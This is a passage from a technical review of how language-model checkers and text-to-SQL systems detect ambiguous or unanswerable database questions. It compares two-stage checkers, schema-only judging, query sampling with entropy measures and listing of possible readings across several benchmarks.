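Together with the 382 correct labels, this means that the two-stage checker stopped at least 725 of the 1,050 ambiguous questions, or 69%. The same calculation for the other models gives the share of ambiguous questions that got through with a query:

| Model | Single pass | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55–58% | 24–31% |
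| GPT-5 mini | 47–49% | 1–9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68–74% | 18–22% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 59–70% | 4–5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51–68% | 3–8% |

Lee and colleagues say that ambiguous questions are infrequently labelled unanswerable. That is roughly true of the single-pass checker with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not of the two-stage checker.

A wrong label is still harmful because a manager who could have supplied a cut-off may give up, but at least she doesn't receive a false number.

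The breakdown by kind needs the same caution, and Lee and colleagues give it only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the candidate query, recall rose from 33.1% to 56.9% on unclear references but fell from 32.6% to 30.1% on vague questions and from 29.1% to 22.1% on vague words. The checker correctly classified 83 more questions with unclear references, 24 fewer with vague words and 9 fewer vague questions. Its instructions define a question as unanswerable if it needs information that the database lacks. A missing definition of "high risk" could count as such information, so the lower recall on vague words may reflect questions labelled unanswerable rather than approved.

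The two-stage checker mislabelled many answerable questions. With two stages, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 18.7% of the questions that had a correct query as ambiguous or unanswerable, compared with 0.5% in a single pass. For GPT-5 mini, the rate rose from 0.7% to 14.4%. In the table, preservation rises for Llama and Qwen, but only because their single-pass versions had damaged so many correct queries. Their versions with verification preserved about 97%, which was 28 points more than the two-stage checker with Llama and 24 points more with Qwen.

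### What else changed with the prompt

It is tempting to conclude that the candidate query misleads the checker. The experiment can't establish this, because the two prompts differ in other ways:

| | Single-pass checker | Classifier in the two-stage checker |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate query and its result | Included | Absent |
| SQL guidelines | Included | Absent |
| Definition of a vague word | Included, with an example | Absent |
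| Instruction to assume nothing unstated | Included | Absent |
| Task | Label the question, and keep or correct the query | Label the question |

Some of these differences would probably lower the classifier's scores. Its instructions cover unclear references, several possible interpretations and questions too vague to understand, but not individual vague words. They also define a question as answerable if all the required tables, columns and relationships exist. A question about "enough doses of divalproex" meets that condition because the database stores prescriptions.

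The missing guidelines probably explain some of the false flags. Under one guideline, the model should use the earliest diagnosis time if a patient has several records. Without it, a question about when a patient was diagnosed has more than one answer. In the formal definition, the classifier has a smaller set K of supplied definitions, so "ambiguous" can be the right label for its input and still count as an error.

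Much of the gain could come from the simpler task. A model that only has to label a question can give all its reasoning to the question, and it might do better even if it sees the candidate query. Separating these explanations would require running the single-pass prompt with and without the candidate query and changing nothing else, which Lee and colleagues did not do. Their comparison is good evidence for judging the question in a separate step, but weaker evidence that seeing a query causes the model to miss ambiguous or unanswerable questions.

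### Combining the two judgments

Lee and colleagues also built hybrids, which add the classifier's label and reasoning to the prompt of a checker that sees the candidate. The checker can then follow the classifier or overrule it. The best results came from GPT-5 mini with self-review:

| GPT-5 mini | Correct queries preserved | Incorrect queries corrected | Ambiguity recall | Ambiguity precision |
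|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 95.7% | 62.6% | 44.3% | 75.5% |
| Two-stage | 82.4% | 55.1% | 73.7% | 68.1% |
| Self-review with the classifier's output | 93.2% | 68.1% | 68.5% | 84.9% |

The hybrid caught 254 more ambiguous questions than the single pass and preserved 26 fewer correct queries. Its precision also rose, which answers the reasonable objection to the two-stage results that a checker can always raise its recall by flagging more of everything. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the same pattern in a simpler hybrid without self-review, where recall rose from 13.2% to 33.2% and preservation fell by only 2.5 points.

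Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less. In the simple hybrid its recall was 39.1%, higher than in either the single pass or the two-stage checker, and it preserved 95.5% of the correct queries. (The published recall for its hybrid with self-review, 32.9%, must be treated with care, because the breakdown by kind implies about 40.5%.)

The hybrids worked less well with the two open models. Llama preserved at most 75.0% of the correct queries and Qwen at most 86.1%, because they adopted many of the classifier's false flags. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes the same weakness in judges that can inspect a system for themselves. Two judges examined a database migration and both confirmed that all 200 rows had moved, but one had received a false warning from a supposed expert screening and failed the run anyway. A classifier's label can mislead a weak checker in the same way, and presumably a confident-looking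 query can too.

### When seeing the query helps

For some errors, the query is also the best evidence a judge can have. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on answers about perovskite solar cells. A judge accepted 46.6% of the incorrect answers when it saw only the question and an answer derived from SQL, and 26.0% when it also saw the executed query and its output. Those errors were in the calculation, which a reader can trace in the SQL, but a reader can't use the same method to find a word from the question that the query left out.

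Seeing a query's output can also mislead a judge. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) examined a judge that sees a question, its SQL and the first ten rows of the result. Running on GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, the judge rejected 77% of the faithful queries in a sample weighted towards disputed cases. Often this was because the result included codes such as "E" or "z" and the judge treated only A to D as valid. When the researchers removed the rows, the judge rejected only 7% of the faithful queries but accepted 60% of the unfaithful ones, up from 14%, so it was still unreliable. Other changes to the prompt had a similar effect, so the rows were not the only cause.

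Stronger models did far better at this task. On 200 randomly chosen questions, Claude Opus 4.7 and the open model Qwen3.6-27B agreed with the human labels almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.93 and 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But an earlier stage of the pipeline had already filtered out many ambiguous and unanswerable questions. The result therefore shows that newer models can tell whether a query fits a clear question, but not how they would handle a question like "Sodium?".

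A third approach is to score the question and the query separately and combine the scores. *TraceSQL* (Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) turns each question-query pair into 67 features, ten of which come from an ambiguity detector, and trains a small model on them to predict whether the query is correct. On the BIRD benchmark, the model reached an F1 of 66.5%, compared with 61.9% for a specially trained language model. The gain is modest, and the test does not show how many ambiguous questions the detector caught, because it measures only how well the model predicts whether the query is correct.

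### What newer models do

The checkers in SCARE ran on models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates have probably changed. Later tests use different questions, but they suggest that the basic difficulty remains.

*EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin et al., 2026) tested newer models on the MIMIC-IV records. Its questions come in pairs that differ in one condition, so that the records support an answer to only one of them. An unsupported question might ask for the first insulin dose after a high potassium result when the patient received no insulin after that result. Success on an unsupported question meant declining to answer and giving evidence for declining. Models that could run queries and inspect the results succeeded on 62.2% of the supported questions and 37.9% of the unsupported ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 83.4% and 58.4%. Extra instructions to check the evidence changed the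 large models' scores on unsupported questions by between −0.5 and +6.1 points, similar to the small gains from SCARE's review loops. However, these questions are precise and test how models handle missing records rather than vague wording.

*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) deals more directly with vague wording. It studies requests that leave a calculation open. "The average rental price per day", for example, can mean the average of each film's daily price, or the average price divided by the average rental period. For two $6 films, one rented for two days and the other for six, the first reading gives $2.00 and the second gives $1.50. The researchers gave 204 such requests to four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and told them to state any assumption and add SQL for other readings. Among the open requests for which a model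 could compute both readings when asked, it returned both for 15% to 58%, depending on the model.

Xu and colleagues then split the work, much as the two-stage checker does. One call decides whether the request is open, and a separate call answers each reading. This returned every reading for 29 to 63 percentage points more of the open requests than a single answer did. That gain somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because a single query can hardly ever return two readings and so starts near zero. More importantly, precision on clear requests did not drop, probably because their system responds to an open request with several answers, so a false alarm only gives the user an extra number. SCARE's classifier responds with a refusal, so a false alarm there withholds the answer.

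Deciding before writing the query also helps only if the model keeps to its decision. When Li and colleagues had their agent plan its clarifying questions before writing any SQL, it planned 4.1 per task but asked only 3.3, dropping the rest without comment once it judged that it could write the query. The researchers then stored the plan outside the conversation and blocked the final query until the agent had asked or explicitly dropped every planned question. The share of known ambiguities that the agent asked about rose from 80.8% to 87.5%.

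Removing the candidate query is not enough by itself to make models detect flawed questions reliably. Lin and colleagues tested 16 models without giving them a finished query, and one version of the prompt warned that the question might contain errors. On average, the models still detected only 24% of the ambiguous questions and 19% of those with an unclear intent, although they detected 97% of the questions that contradicted themselves. The prompt asked for SQL in the same reply, however, so each model judged the question while preparing its own query. A stronger prompt, which asserted that the question was flawed, raised detection across all kinds of flaw from 67% to 93%, but it also cut the share of sound questions that the models accepted as valid from 83% to 32%.

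## Judging a question from its wording and the database schema alone

A checker can also judge a question before anyone has written a query. It receives the question, the schema and perhaps some definitions or sample rows, and returns a label. In a simpler design, a single model either writes SQL or refuses. Since there is no candidate query, a finished-looking query can't make a vague question seem clear. But a schema describes how a database is organised, not what it contains, so the checker can detect only some problems from it.

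### Missing columns, values and links

Suppose the example hospital also keeps a table called `doctors`, with each doctor's name and specialty, and no column that connects it to `admissions`. The manager might then meet three kinds of gap:

| Question | What the schema shows | What a careless query returns |
|---|---|---|
| What is the address of patient 102? | No column for addresses | "Clinic referral", under the wrong heading |
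| How many patients arrived by helicopter? | A column for admission location, but not the entries in it | 0 |
| Which doctor treated patient 102? | Both tables, but no link between them | Every doctor in the hospital |

The missing column is the easiest problem to spot, because a model can search the schema and find nothing that means "address". The schema doesn't help with the helicopter question, because it lists `admission_location` but not its values. In the doctor question, every important noun matches something in the schema, so to find the problem the model has to look for a path from patients to doctors and notice that there isn't one.

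*PRACTIQ* (Dong, Ashok Kumar and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark built around gaps like these. For most of its eight kinds of problem, the researchers left the user's question unchanged and altered the database, for example by deleting a column that the question needed. They also tested DIN-SQL, a leading text-to-SQL method of the time, which had no way to refuse. When they had deleted the column the user wanted to see, DIN-SQL used it anyway in 23 of 51 cases and wrote some other wrong query in the remaining 28. On 50 questions that needed an impossible join, it invented columns or wrote broken SQL 28 times and joined the tables on unrelated columns 22 times. A database will normally reject a query that uses an invented column, but it can run a join on unrelated columns and return an answer that the data doesn't support.

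It is less clear that a missing value makes a question unanswerable. Dong and colleagues give that label to a request for the home ground of the New York Yankees, in a table that doesn't list the team, and Saxer and colleagues give it to a request for genes "overexpressed in Martian cancer tissues". But under the formal definition, each question arguably has a correct query, which returns nothing. Zero may be the right answer to the helicopter question, or it may be wrong because the hospital records such arrivals as "air ambulance". Low scores on missing values therefore partly reflect a doubtful label. The human annotators in PRACTIQ also often marked these questions answerable, because they assumed the value was in the database but not among the examples they saw.

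Showing the model some stored values helps a little. The best model in PRACTIQ, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sorted questions into nine classes (the eight problems and "answerable") with 74.3% accuracy when an approximate text search supplied the values, and 77.4% when the researchers supplied exactly the right ones. Human annotators reached about 88% on a sample.

A model may also mistake sample rows for the whole table. If none of five sample rows mentions a helicopter, that is weak evidence that the other million rows don't either. When Lin and colleagues classified their models' failures, 1.5% of those under a plain prompt involved treating part of a schema or a few examples as conclusive. The share was 58.1% when the prompt told the model the question was flawed, apparently because models that had to find a flaw treated whatever was missing from the input as the flaw.

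### What rules and examples add

The easiest way to build a checker is to add instructions to the prompt of the model that writes the SQL. Saxer and colleagues tried this on their database of cancer biomarkers, which has 25 tables and 106 columns. They wrote 80 problem questions with GPT-4o's help, ten in each of eight categories. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the schema, including data types, links and column comments, and rules for when to reply "unanswerable question" instead of writing SQL. Some versions of the prompt also included up to five examples of answerable questions with their SQL, up to five examples of unanswerable questions, or both. A program picked the examples most similar to the question.

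Given only rules, the model refused 37% of the problem questions. Adding examples of both answerable and unanswerable questions raised this to about 80%. With only answerable examples it refused 49% on average, and with only unanswerable ones 43%. It is surprising that answerable examples helped more, but the difference is only about five questions. Accuracy on 99 answerable questions stayed at around 60% when unanswerable examples were added, so the higher detection rate did not come from refusing everything.

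The best results for individual categories were far apart:

| Kind of problem | Example | Refused, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing column | The 3D structure of a gene's product | Nearly all |
| Unclear reference | "What are the genes that cause it?" | 10 |
| Vague comparison | "Which biomarkers are more reliable?" | 9 |
| Missing value | Genes in Martian cancer tissues | 5 |
| Several columns fit | "What is the score for EGFR in lung cancer?" | 3 |

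When several columns fitted the question, the model often found one of them, used it and looked no further.

With ten questions per category, a score of 3 is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, so the test can't establish that column ambiguity is harder to detect than a missing value. But the gap between column ambiguity and missing columns is too wide to be due to chance.

The overall figure of 80% is probably optimistic. The unanswerable examples came from the test set, excluding the question being asked, so a question about Martian tissue may have come with several similar questions and the right reply to each. The scoring was also generous, since it counted any refusal as a success even when the model should have asked the user a question. The same model also did well by that standard in Lee and colleagues' two-stage checker, although it often mislabeled ambiguous questions.

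Even so, instructions given in advance helped more than the same study's repair loop, which removed database errors but left more wrong results.

Newer models also respond strongly to instructions, though not always in a useful way. These are the averages for the 16 models that Lin and colleagues tested with three prompts:

| Prompt | Flawed questions detected | Sound questions that received SQL |
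|---|---|---|
| Write SQL for this question | 31.9% | 98.8% |
| The question may contain errors | 67.2% | 90.3% |
| The question is flawed | 93.1% | 52.3% |

On average, a mild warning doubles detection and most sound questions still get a query, but models respond to the same warning very differently. After the warning, DeepSeek V3.2 detected 89.8% of the flaws but wrote SQL for only 45.5% of the sound questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 70.6% and wrote SQL for 99.5%. Because the trade-off between catching problems and refusing good questions varies by model, anyone who adds a warning to a prompt needs to test it on sound questions with the model they intend to use.

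### Easy gaps, hard gaps and easy tests

The warning helped most with gaps that are explicit in the input. Models still missed most of the ambiguous questions, but they did much better on most questions that the database could not answer:

| Kind of flaw | Detected after the warning |
|---|---|
| The question conflicts with the schema | 92.3% |
| SQL cannot express the request | 90.0% |
| The answer needs outside knowledge | 86.1% |
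| A concept matches nothing in the schema | 75.7% |
| The question omits a necessary condition | 61.1% |
| The schema lacks something the question needs | 58.6% |

The top and bottom rows seem to describe the same problem, but their scores are 34 points apart because Lin and colleagues made the questions differently. A model rewrote the top row's questions so that they no longer fitted the database, while the bottom row's are ordinary questions with part of the schema removed. A rewritten question may contain something that obviously doesn't belong, whereas a question that has lost its column still sounds as if it fits the database, and a neighbouring column may look like a fair substitute. Sometimes the substitute may even work. If a table loses its age column but keeps dates of birth, a query can still find the patients over 65. The bottom row's questions did not go through the human review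 that the others did, so some of the apparent misses may be correct answers.

Papicchio, Cagliero and Papotti (2025), in *SQUAB*, compared three kinds of unanswerable question with far more examples of each, between 89 and 222, though on models that are now old. The models could see the schema and rows from the table, and their instructions were to reply that a question was not answerable when that was the case. The researchers used public tables from AMBROSIA and tables from Beaver, a benchmark built on an enterprise database. This is the share of questions that each model caught:

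| Kind of question | Tables | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing column | Public | 66% | 55% | 29% |
| Missing column | Enterprise | 41% | 28% | 0% |
| Undefined calculation | Public | 43% | 29% | 7% |
| Undefined calculation | Enterprise | 45% | 24% | 0% |
| Beyond SQL | Public | 91% | 90% | 35% |
| Beyond SQL | Enterprise | 78% | 71% | 0% |

The two stronger models usually recognised when a request was beyond SQL, such as one for the score of a basketball team's next game. SQL could compute an undefined calculation such as a player's "efficiency score", but nobody has specified the formula, so a model can make one up as easily as a cut-off for high risk. The models detected missing columns much less often on the enterprise tables, perhaps because the column names are less familiar. Each question concerned a single table, so the test did not cover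 missing links between tables.

Papicchio and colleagues also asked GPT-4o directly for unanswerable questions, giving it a table, a description of the category and three examples. These questions were much easier to detect. On public tables, Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 99% of the questions GPT-4o wrote this way that asked for an undefined calculation, compared with 29% of SQUAB's. SQUAB starts from a working query, inserts an invented column or function, and then has GPT-4o turn the altered query into a question, so the result has the same form as questions people do ask databases. A detection rate therefore depends heavily on how researchers write the test questions. This may partly explain the near-perfect score for missing columns in the cancer database, because GPT-4o also drafted those questions from a direct prompt, before the researchers selected among them.

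But a harder question may be wrongly labelled as unanswerable. SQUAB keeps a question as unanswerable if its own altered query fails to run, but some other query might still answer it. For ABISS, Sullutrone and colleagues had three large models try to answer every supposedly unanswerable question. They rejected 39.6% of the questions at that stage, more than at any of the other nine stages of their filter. The same three models had written the questions, after being shown the schema and sample rows and explicitly told to write something unanswerable. If models fail at that so often, a checker that looks at the same schema will probably also refuse some questions that a less obvious query could answer.

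Results that mix several kinds of question are hard to interpret. *To RAG or Not to RAG, That Is the Question* introduces Ambrosia+, which adds 2,535 unanswerable questions to AMBROSIA for a total of 6,777 examples. A system trained to route questions and generate their possible interpretations achieved full coverage on 73.0% of the benchmark, compared with 30.5% for an earlier method. Ambiguous and unanswerable questions both count toward these scores, so neither score is a detection rate for either kind.

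### When an early label settles too much

Sullutrone and colleagues also tested whether a model does better if it labels a question before answering. They ran eight open models, with 7 to 122 billion parameters, on about 1,000 questions from each of two sets, one using databases from BIRD and the other from Spider, an older text-to-SQL benchmark. Each model received the question, the schema with sample data and any supplied definitions, and chose one of 13 detailed labels. It could then ask a simulated user up to three questions before it had to write a query or explain why none was possible.

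On the BIRD-based set, the eight models correctly classified between 42.1% and 70.5% of the questions as answerable, ambiguous or unanswerable. Seven of the set's 13 detailed labels are kinds of ambiguity, and each label has the same number of questions, so a checker that called every question ambiguous would score 54%. Nvidia's Nemotron, the best of the eight, scored well above that, while Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-7B scored below it. As Sullutrone and colleagues stress, the models detected a problem more reliably than they identified its exact subtype, but most were not reliable at either.

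The researchers then varied what the model knew when the conversation began. The paired figures are for the BIRD-based and Spider-based sets, and the second column averages the two:

| What the model received | Asked the user about an ambiguous question | Correct result, ambiguous questions | Correct explanation, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true label | 99.5% | 32.3% / 39.8% | 87.6% / 90.7% |
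| Its own label | 40.9% | 17.6% / 22.6% | 67.5% / 72.5% |
| Definitions of all the labels | 62.6% | 21.0% / 25.3% | 61.6% / 67.0% |
| Only the three broad types | 66.9% | 21.1% / 26.7% | 63.1% / 64.1% |

Models asked for clarification less often when they first labelled the question themselves than when they skipped that step. A likely reason is that they don't reconsider a wrong label. A model that has labelled "List recent courses" as answerable chooses a date, while a model with no label can still notice, while writing the query's conditions, that it has no date to use.

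Choosing a label early does the most damage when the model is bad at labelling. The clearest drop was in Gemma 3 27B, which on the BIRD-based set asked for clarification in 96.0% of ambiguous conversations when it had only the definitions, but in 26.8% when it had first used them to choose a label. The three largest models lost much less. They averaged 55% with their own label and 63% with the three broad types, while the other five averaged 31% and 71%.

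Not all of the lost clarifying questions come from the label "answerable", because a model that wrongly labels an ambiguous question "unanswerable" may also refuse instead of asking for clarification. The clarification rates cover only ambiguous questions, so they don't show how often the same models asked users to clarify questions that were already clear. The additional clarifying questions were mostly useful, however. In the simulated user's judgement, 90.0% of the clarifying questions asked without a label step addressed the real problem, compared with 97.5% when models used their own label.

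For unanswerable questions, models explained the problem correctly somewhat more often when they first labeled it themselves than when they had no label, presumably because choosing among detailed labels made them work out what was missing.

SCARE compared labelling the question first with a single-pass checker that was given a candidate query, and labelling first usually raised recall on ambiguous questions. None of the four settings here includes a candidate query, so these results need not contradict SCARE's. Both sets of results support judging the question early and treating "answerable" as provisional, so that the system can still stop and ask the user at a later step.

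### After the user has answered

Models often wrote the wrong query even after asking the right question. When given the true label, they asked for clarification almost every time, and 93.9% of their clarifying questions addressed the real problem. Yet they produced a correct result for only about a third of the ambiguous questions on the BIRD-based set and two-fifths on the Spider-based one. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, often kept asking questions. On the BIRD-based set, with the true label, it moved on to a final reply in only 8.2% of cases after receiving a relevant answer. Stronger models usually moved on at once and then wrote the wrong SQL.

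Much of the shortfall is unrelated to ambiguity, because the same models answered only 44.9% and 49.9% of the clear questions correctly. Their accuracy on clarified questions was about 72% of their accuracy on clear ones with the BIRD-based set and 80% with the Spider-based set. PRACTIQ reports a similar pattern on easier databases. After a scripted exchange that settled what the user wanted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote correct SQL for 71.3% of the problem questions, compared with 79.2% of the ordinary ones.

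The benchmark probably accounts for some of the errors. Two experts reviewed a small sample from the BIRD-based set, four questions per label, and judged 75.0% of the gold queries correct. When the gold query is incorrect, a model that writes the right query could be marked wrong.

The filter that removes obvious readings also makes guessing without clarification look worse than it might be in practice. The three large models used to identify obvious readings are among the eight tested, so their most likely guesses are unlikely to match the readings that remain. The filter is sensible for testing whether a model produces clarifying questions, but the low accuracy without clarification doesn't show how often a default reading would satisfy real users.

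The hardest unanswerable questions in ABISS were those that needed a link missing from the schema. When models relied on their own labels, they explained missing links much less accurately than other gaps, such as missing columns. Their explanations improved sharply when they were given the true label, so the difficulty was in noticing that the link was missing rather than in explaining it.

An ordinary program could therefore help detect missing links. It could treat tables as points and declared links as lines, then search for a route between the tables a question needs. If there is none, the checker has a specific reason to doubt the question. But databases don't always declare their links, so a missing route can be a false alarm. A route can also represent the wrong relationship. For example, if `admissions` recorded the doctor who signed each patient's discharge papers, it would connect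 patients to doctors without showing who treated them.

### Doubts that arise only in the SQL

Some questions seem clear when read alongside the schema and become unclear only when someone starts to write the query. Suppose the hospital manager asks on June 1 for the average length of stay. The columns exist and the wording contains no vague term, but two of the four stays in the example table have no discharge date. The average is 4 days if the query leaves those stays out, as SQL's AVG function does by default with empty values, and 6 days if it counts them up to June 1.

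*Two Surfaces of Ambiguity* (Liu and Erdelt, 2026) tested how well models can identify ambiguities without writing any SQL. Models received the question, the schema, column descriptions and a knowledge base, and were told to list every ambiguity. The questions in the 300 tasks contain 1,285 annotated ambiguities. Models were generally good at finding ambiguities in what the user meant, including vague terms and words that could refer to several parts of the schema, though results varied by kind. They were weaker on how to treat empty values, which type of join to use and how to handle division by zero. Such choices about the SQL, which also include sort order and rounding, make up 459 of the annotated ambiguities (36%).

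The models found substantially fewer ambiguities in the SQL when Liu and Erdelt worded the instruction to direct attention to the user's intent. Repeating the neutral instruction ten times and merging the resulting lists recovered some of the missed ambiguities, but took eleven model calls instead of one.

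## Comparing several queries written for the same question

Some choices, such as how to treat an empty discharge date, are easier to see in SQL than in the question. But a single query contains only the option its writer picked, so it doesn't show that there were others. If a model writes ten queries for the same question, the places where they differ can show a checker what the question left open.

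### Turning disagreement into a number

The method has three steps:

1. Sample. The model receives the question and the schema several times and writes a query each time. Its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, has to be high enough for the queries to vary.
2. Group. A program puts queries that mean the same thing into one group.
3. Measure. If the queries spread over several groups, the question may have several readings.

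The usual measure of the spread is entropy. If pᵢ is the share of the queries in group i, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose ten queries for "How many high-risk patients are in the hospital now?" split three ways. Five use a cut-off of 65, three use 80 and two use 70:

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03 nats

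The highest possible value for three groups is ln 3, or about 1.10, so a checker that reads entropy would flag this question.

Suppose ten queries about "enough doses" of a drug all leave out "enough", as the candidate query in Lee and colleagues' benchmark does. All ten fall into one group, so p = 1 and H = 0. The vague word goes undetected because every query reflects the same unstated assumption. More samples help only if the model sometimes produces a query based on a different reading. If it does so 2% of the time, ten samples will include no such query in 82% of cases, and fifty samples in 36%.

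A clear question can also have high entropy. If six of ten queries counting the number of different people include `DISTINCT` and four omit it, the entropy is 0.67 nats, although only one of the two results is right. Entropy measures how much the model's queries vary, and they can vary because the question is ambiguous or because the model makes mistakes.

The entropy also depends on which queries count as the same. Many systems group queries that return the same result on the current data. In the example hospital, cut-offs of 65 and 70 both return 2, so the ten queries form groups of seven and three, and the entropy falls to 0.61 nats. The formal definition of equivalence, which Sullutrone and colleagues use, keeps all three groups. Comparing results is enough for someone who needs today's number, but a query that someone saves and reruns every month needs the stricter definition.

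The probability that a model gives to its own query works badly as a check for SQL, though it is simpler than comparing several queries. Liu and Erdelt explain that the same query can be written in many ways, and the probability is divided among them. Much of the probability also depends on words such as `SELECT` and `FROM`, which appear however the question is interpreted.

### Models that find one reading and stop

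AMBROSIA (2024), Saparina and Lapata's benchmark, gave early evidence that models rarely produce a second reading of an ambiguous question. It has 1,277 ambiguous questions, each with two or three gold queries and a human-written, unambiguous question for every reading. Six models received the whole database and instructions to write a query for each reading if a question was ambiguous.

The best model, Llama 3 70B, found 31% of the gold queries for ambiguous questions. With the same prompt, it found 65% of those for clear questions, and its best recall on clear questions was 66%. It found every reading for only 1.9% of the ambiguous questions, or 3.7% when the prompt included an example.

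The gap between 31% and 66% is partly arithmetic, because a model that answers one of two readings perfectly has a recall of only 50%. A fairer comparison is with a model that answers exactly one reading, at its usual accuracy on clear questions:

| Kind of ambiguity | Recall, clear questions | Expected if it finds one reading | Recall, ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 90.4% | 45% | 41.5% |
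| Attachment | 24.0% | 12% | 12.7% |
| General term | 69.4% | 23% | 35.6% |

A scope question such as "What activities does each gym offer?" can ask for a list for each gym or for the activities that all gyms share. In an attachment question, a phrase may describe one noun or two, as "in engineering" may in the request for professors and students. On both kinds, Llama scored about what it would have scored by finding only one reading of each question. It did somewhat better on questions with general terms such as "banking institution", which Saparina and Lapata call vague. These questions usually have three readings.

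The model also usually produced the same kind of reading. When it got at least one reading of an attachment question right, it applied the phrase to both nouns in 98% of cases. For scope questions, it produced the separate lists in 84% of cases. These biases make repeated sampling inefficient, because most new samples repeat the same reading.

Yet the model wrote an average of 2.4 different queries per ambiguous question and 2.3 per clear one. These queries returned an average of 2.0 different results per ambiguous question and 1.7 per clear one. A checker that counted queries or results could hardly have told the two kinds of question apart. Many of the extra queries were variations on one reading, and others contained errors.

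Saparina and Lapata also asked Llama directly, with a yes-or-no prompt, whether each question was ambiguous. It classified 81.2% of the ambiguous questions correctly but only 26.1% of the clear ones, calling the rest ambiguous. With equal numbers of both kinds, 52% of the questions it called ambiguous would actually be ambiguous, barely more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

These models are now old, but a newer one had similar trouble. Liu and Erdelt gave 1,149 of the ambiguous questions to Qwen3.5-122B:

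| Method | Found every reading | Precision | Different queries per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 2.5% | 45.2% | 2.0 |
| List the readings, then write SQL for each | 7.2% | 44.5% | 2.3 |
| The same, plus ten queries written independently | 9.4% | 38.0% | 3.4 |
| The same, plus ten different queries from one call | 13.4% | 20.9% | 6.9 |

The last method found every reading about five times as often as the ordinary prompt, but four out of five of its queries were wrong. A user who had to choose among seven such queries would not be much better off.

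### Fifty samples or one list

If independent samples keep repeating the favourite reading, it may work better to ask for all the readings at once. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, compared the two on 96 ambiguous questions from AMBROSIA. They distinguish the readings a question has from the readings a particular model can reach. A reading counts as reachable if the model reliably gives the right answer once someone spells that reading out. The table gives the F1 for finding the reachable readings:

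| Method | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty separate samples | 34.4% | 36.1% | 45.5% |
| One request for a list | 38.7% | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| Several lists, then a consistency check | 42.6% | 56.4% | 48.6% |

Asking once for a list scored higher than drawing fifty samples on all three models. Scores vary so much from question to question that the small gaps mean little, but the 17-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini is probably real.

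For each listed answer, the consistency check has the model write a clarified question that should lead to that answer, then answer the question several times, independently of its earlier reply. The system keeps the original answer if it comes back often enough and more often than any other. This improves precision by removing answers that the model can't reproduce. The check can't add a reading that no list contained, so it doesn't help if every list overlooks the ambiguity of "enough". Tang and colleagues note that a model may never propose a reading, even if it could answer that reading when someone stated it.

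### What each method finds

Liu and Erdelt compared listing with sampling on a wider range of problems. Their 300 tasks come from *BIRD-INTERACT*, a benchmark by Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025), who made clear database tasks ambiguous on purpose. The annotators replaced a precise phrase with a vague one such as "elderly people", left out a detail such as the number of decimal places, or removed an entry from the documentation. They linked each gap to the part of the gold query that fills it, so a simulated user could answer questions about it. The tasks contain 1,550 annotated ambiguities, with 1,285 in the questions and 265 from missing documentation.

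Besides the plain list, which involves no SQL, the comparison covered three other methods. In one, the model writes ten different queries in a single call, and a further call compares them and writes clarifying questions. The more expensive version of this makes ten separate calls to get the queries. The last method pools the questions from the list with those from the single-call queries. To score them, another model judged whether each clarifying question matched an annotated ambiguity. This is the overall recall:

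| Method | Model calls | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every ambiguity | 1 | 56.6% | 61.5% | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Ten queries from one call | 2 | 47.2% | 59.8% | 52.6% | 66.0% |
| Ten queries from ten calls | 11 | 47.1% | 61.7% | 52.6% | 64.1% |
| List and one-call queries pooled | 3 | 61.4% | 70.1% | 66.1% | 72.4% |

Pooling raised recall to between 61% and 72%. For the three models tested with both methods, it also did better than repeating the list request ten times, and it used about a quarter as many calls. Requesting the ten queries in separate calls used roughly nine times as much input text as requesting them all at once, with little or no gain.

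The pooled method does well because the two sources find different things. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest of the four models:

| What the question leaves open | Number | List | Ten queries from one call | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague terms such as "recent" | 111 | 87–93% | 73–90% | 90–96% |
| Sort direction | 130 | 37–68% | 28–53% | 40–75% |
| Join type | 69 | 20–38% | 39–86% | 48–89% |
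| Treatment of empty values | 108 | 12–23% | 14–38% | 18–41% |
| Rounding | 115 | 4–10% | 2–15% | 6–19% |

Listing found more vague terms, while sampling found more doubts about join type on every model. The join type decides, for example, whether a museum report includes artefacts with no matching funding record. Sampling was also better on empty values for three models, but on Gemini the difference was only two points. Every model found doubts about sort direction more often by listing, so the split isn't simply between wording and SQL. Presumably "list the top patients" makes a reader think about order, while a reader of a question about artefacts has no reason to think about unmatched rows.

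Every method missed nearly all rounding choices. In many tasks no sampled query rounded, so there was no disagreement to detect. The queries did disagree in 44% of the tasks with an annotated rounding choice, but in 87% of the misses on those tasks, the model that compared them produced no question about rounding. The method therefore also needs a way to decide which differences deserve a question, and the model apparently treated rounding as cosmetic. That is often sensible, but a benchmark that checks decimal places will count it as a miss.

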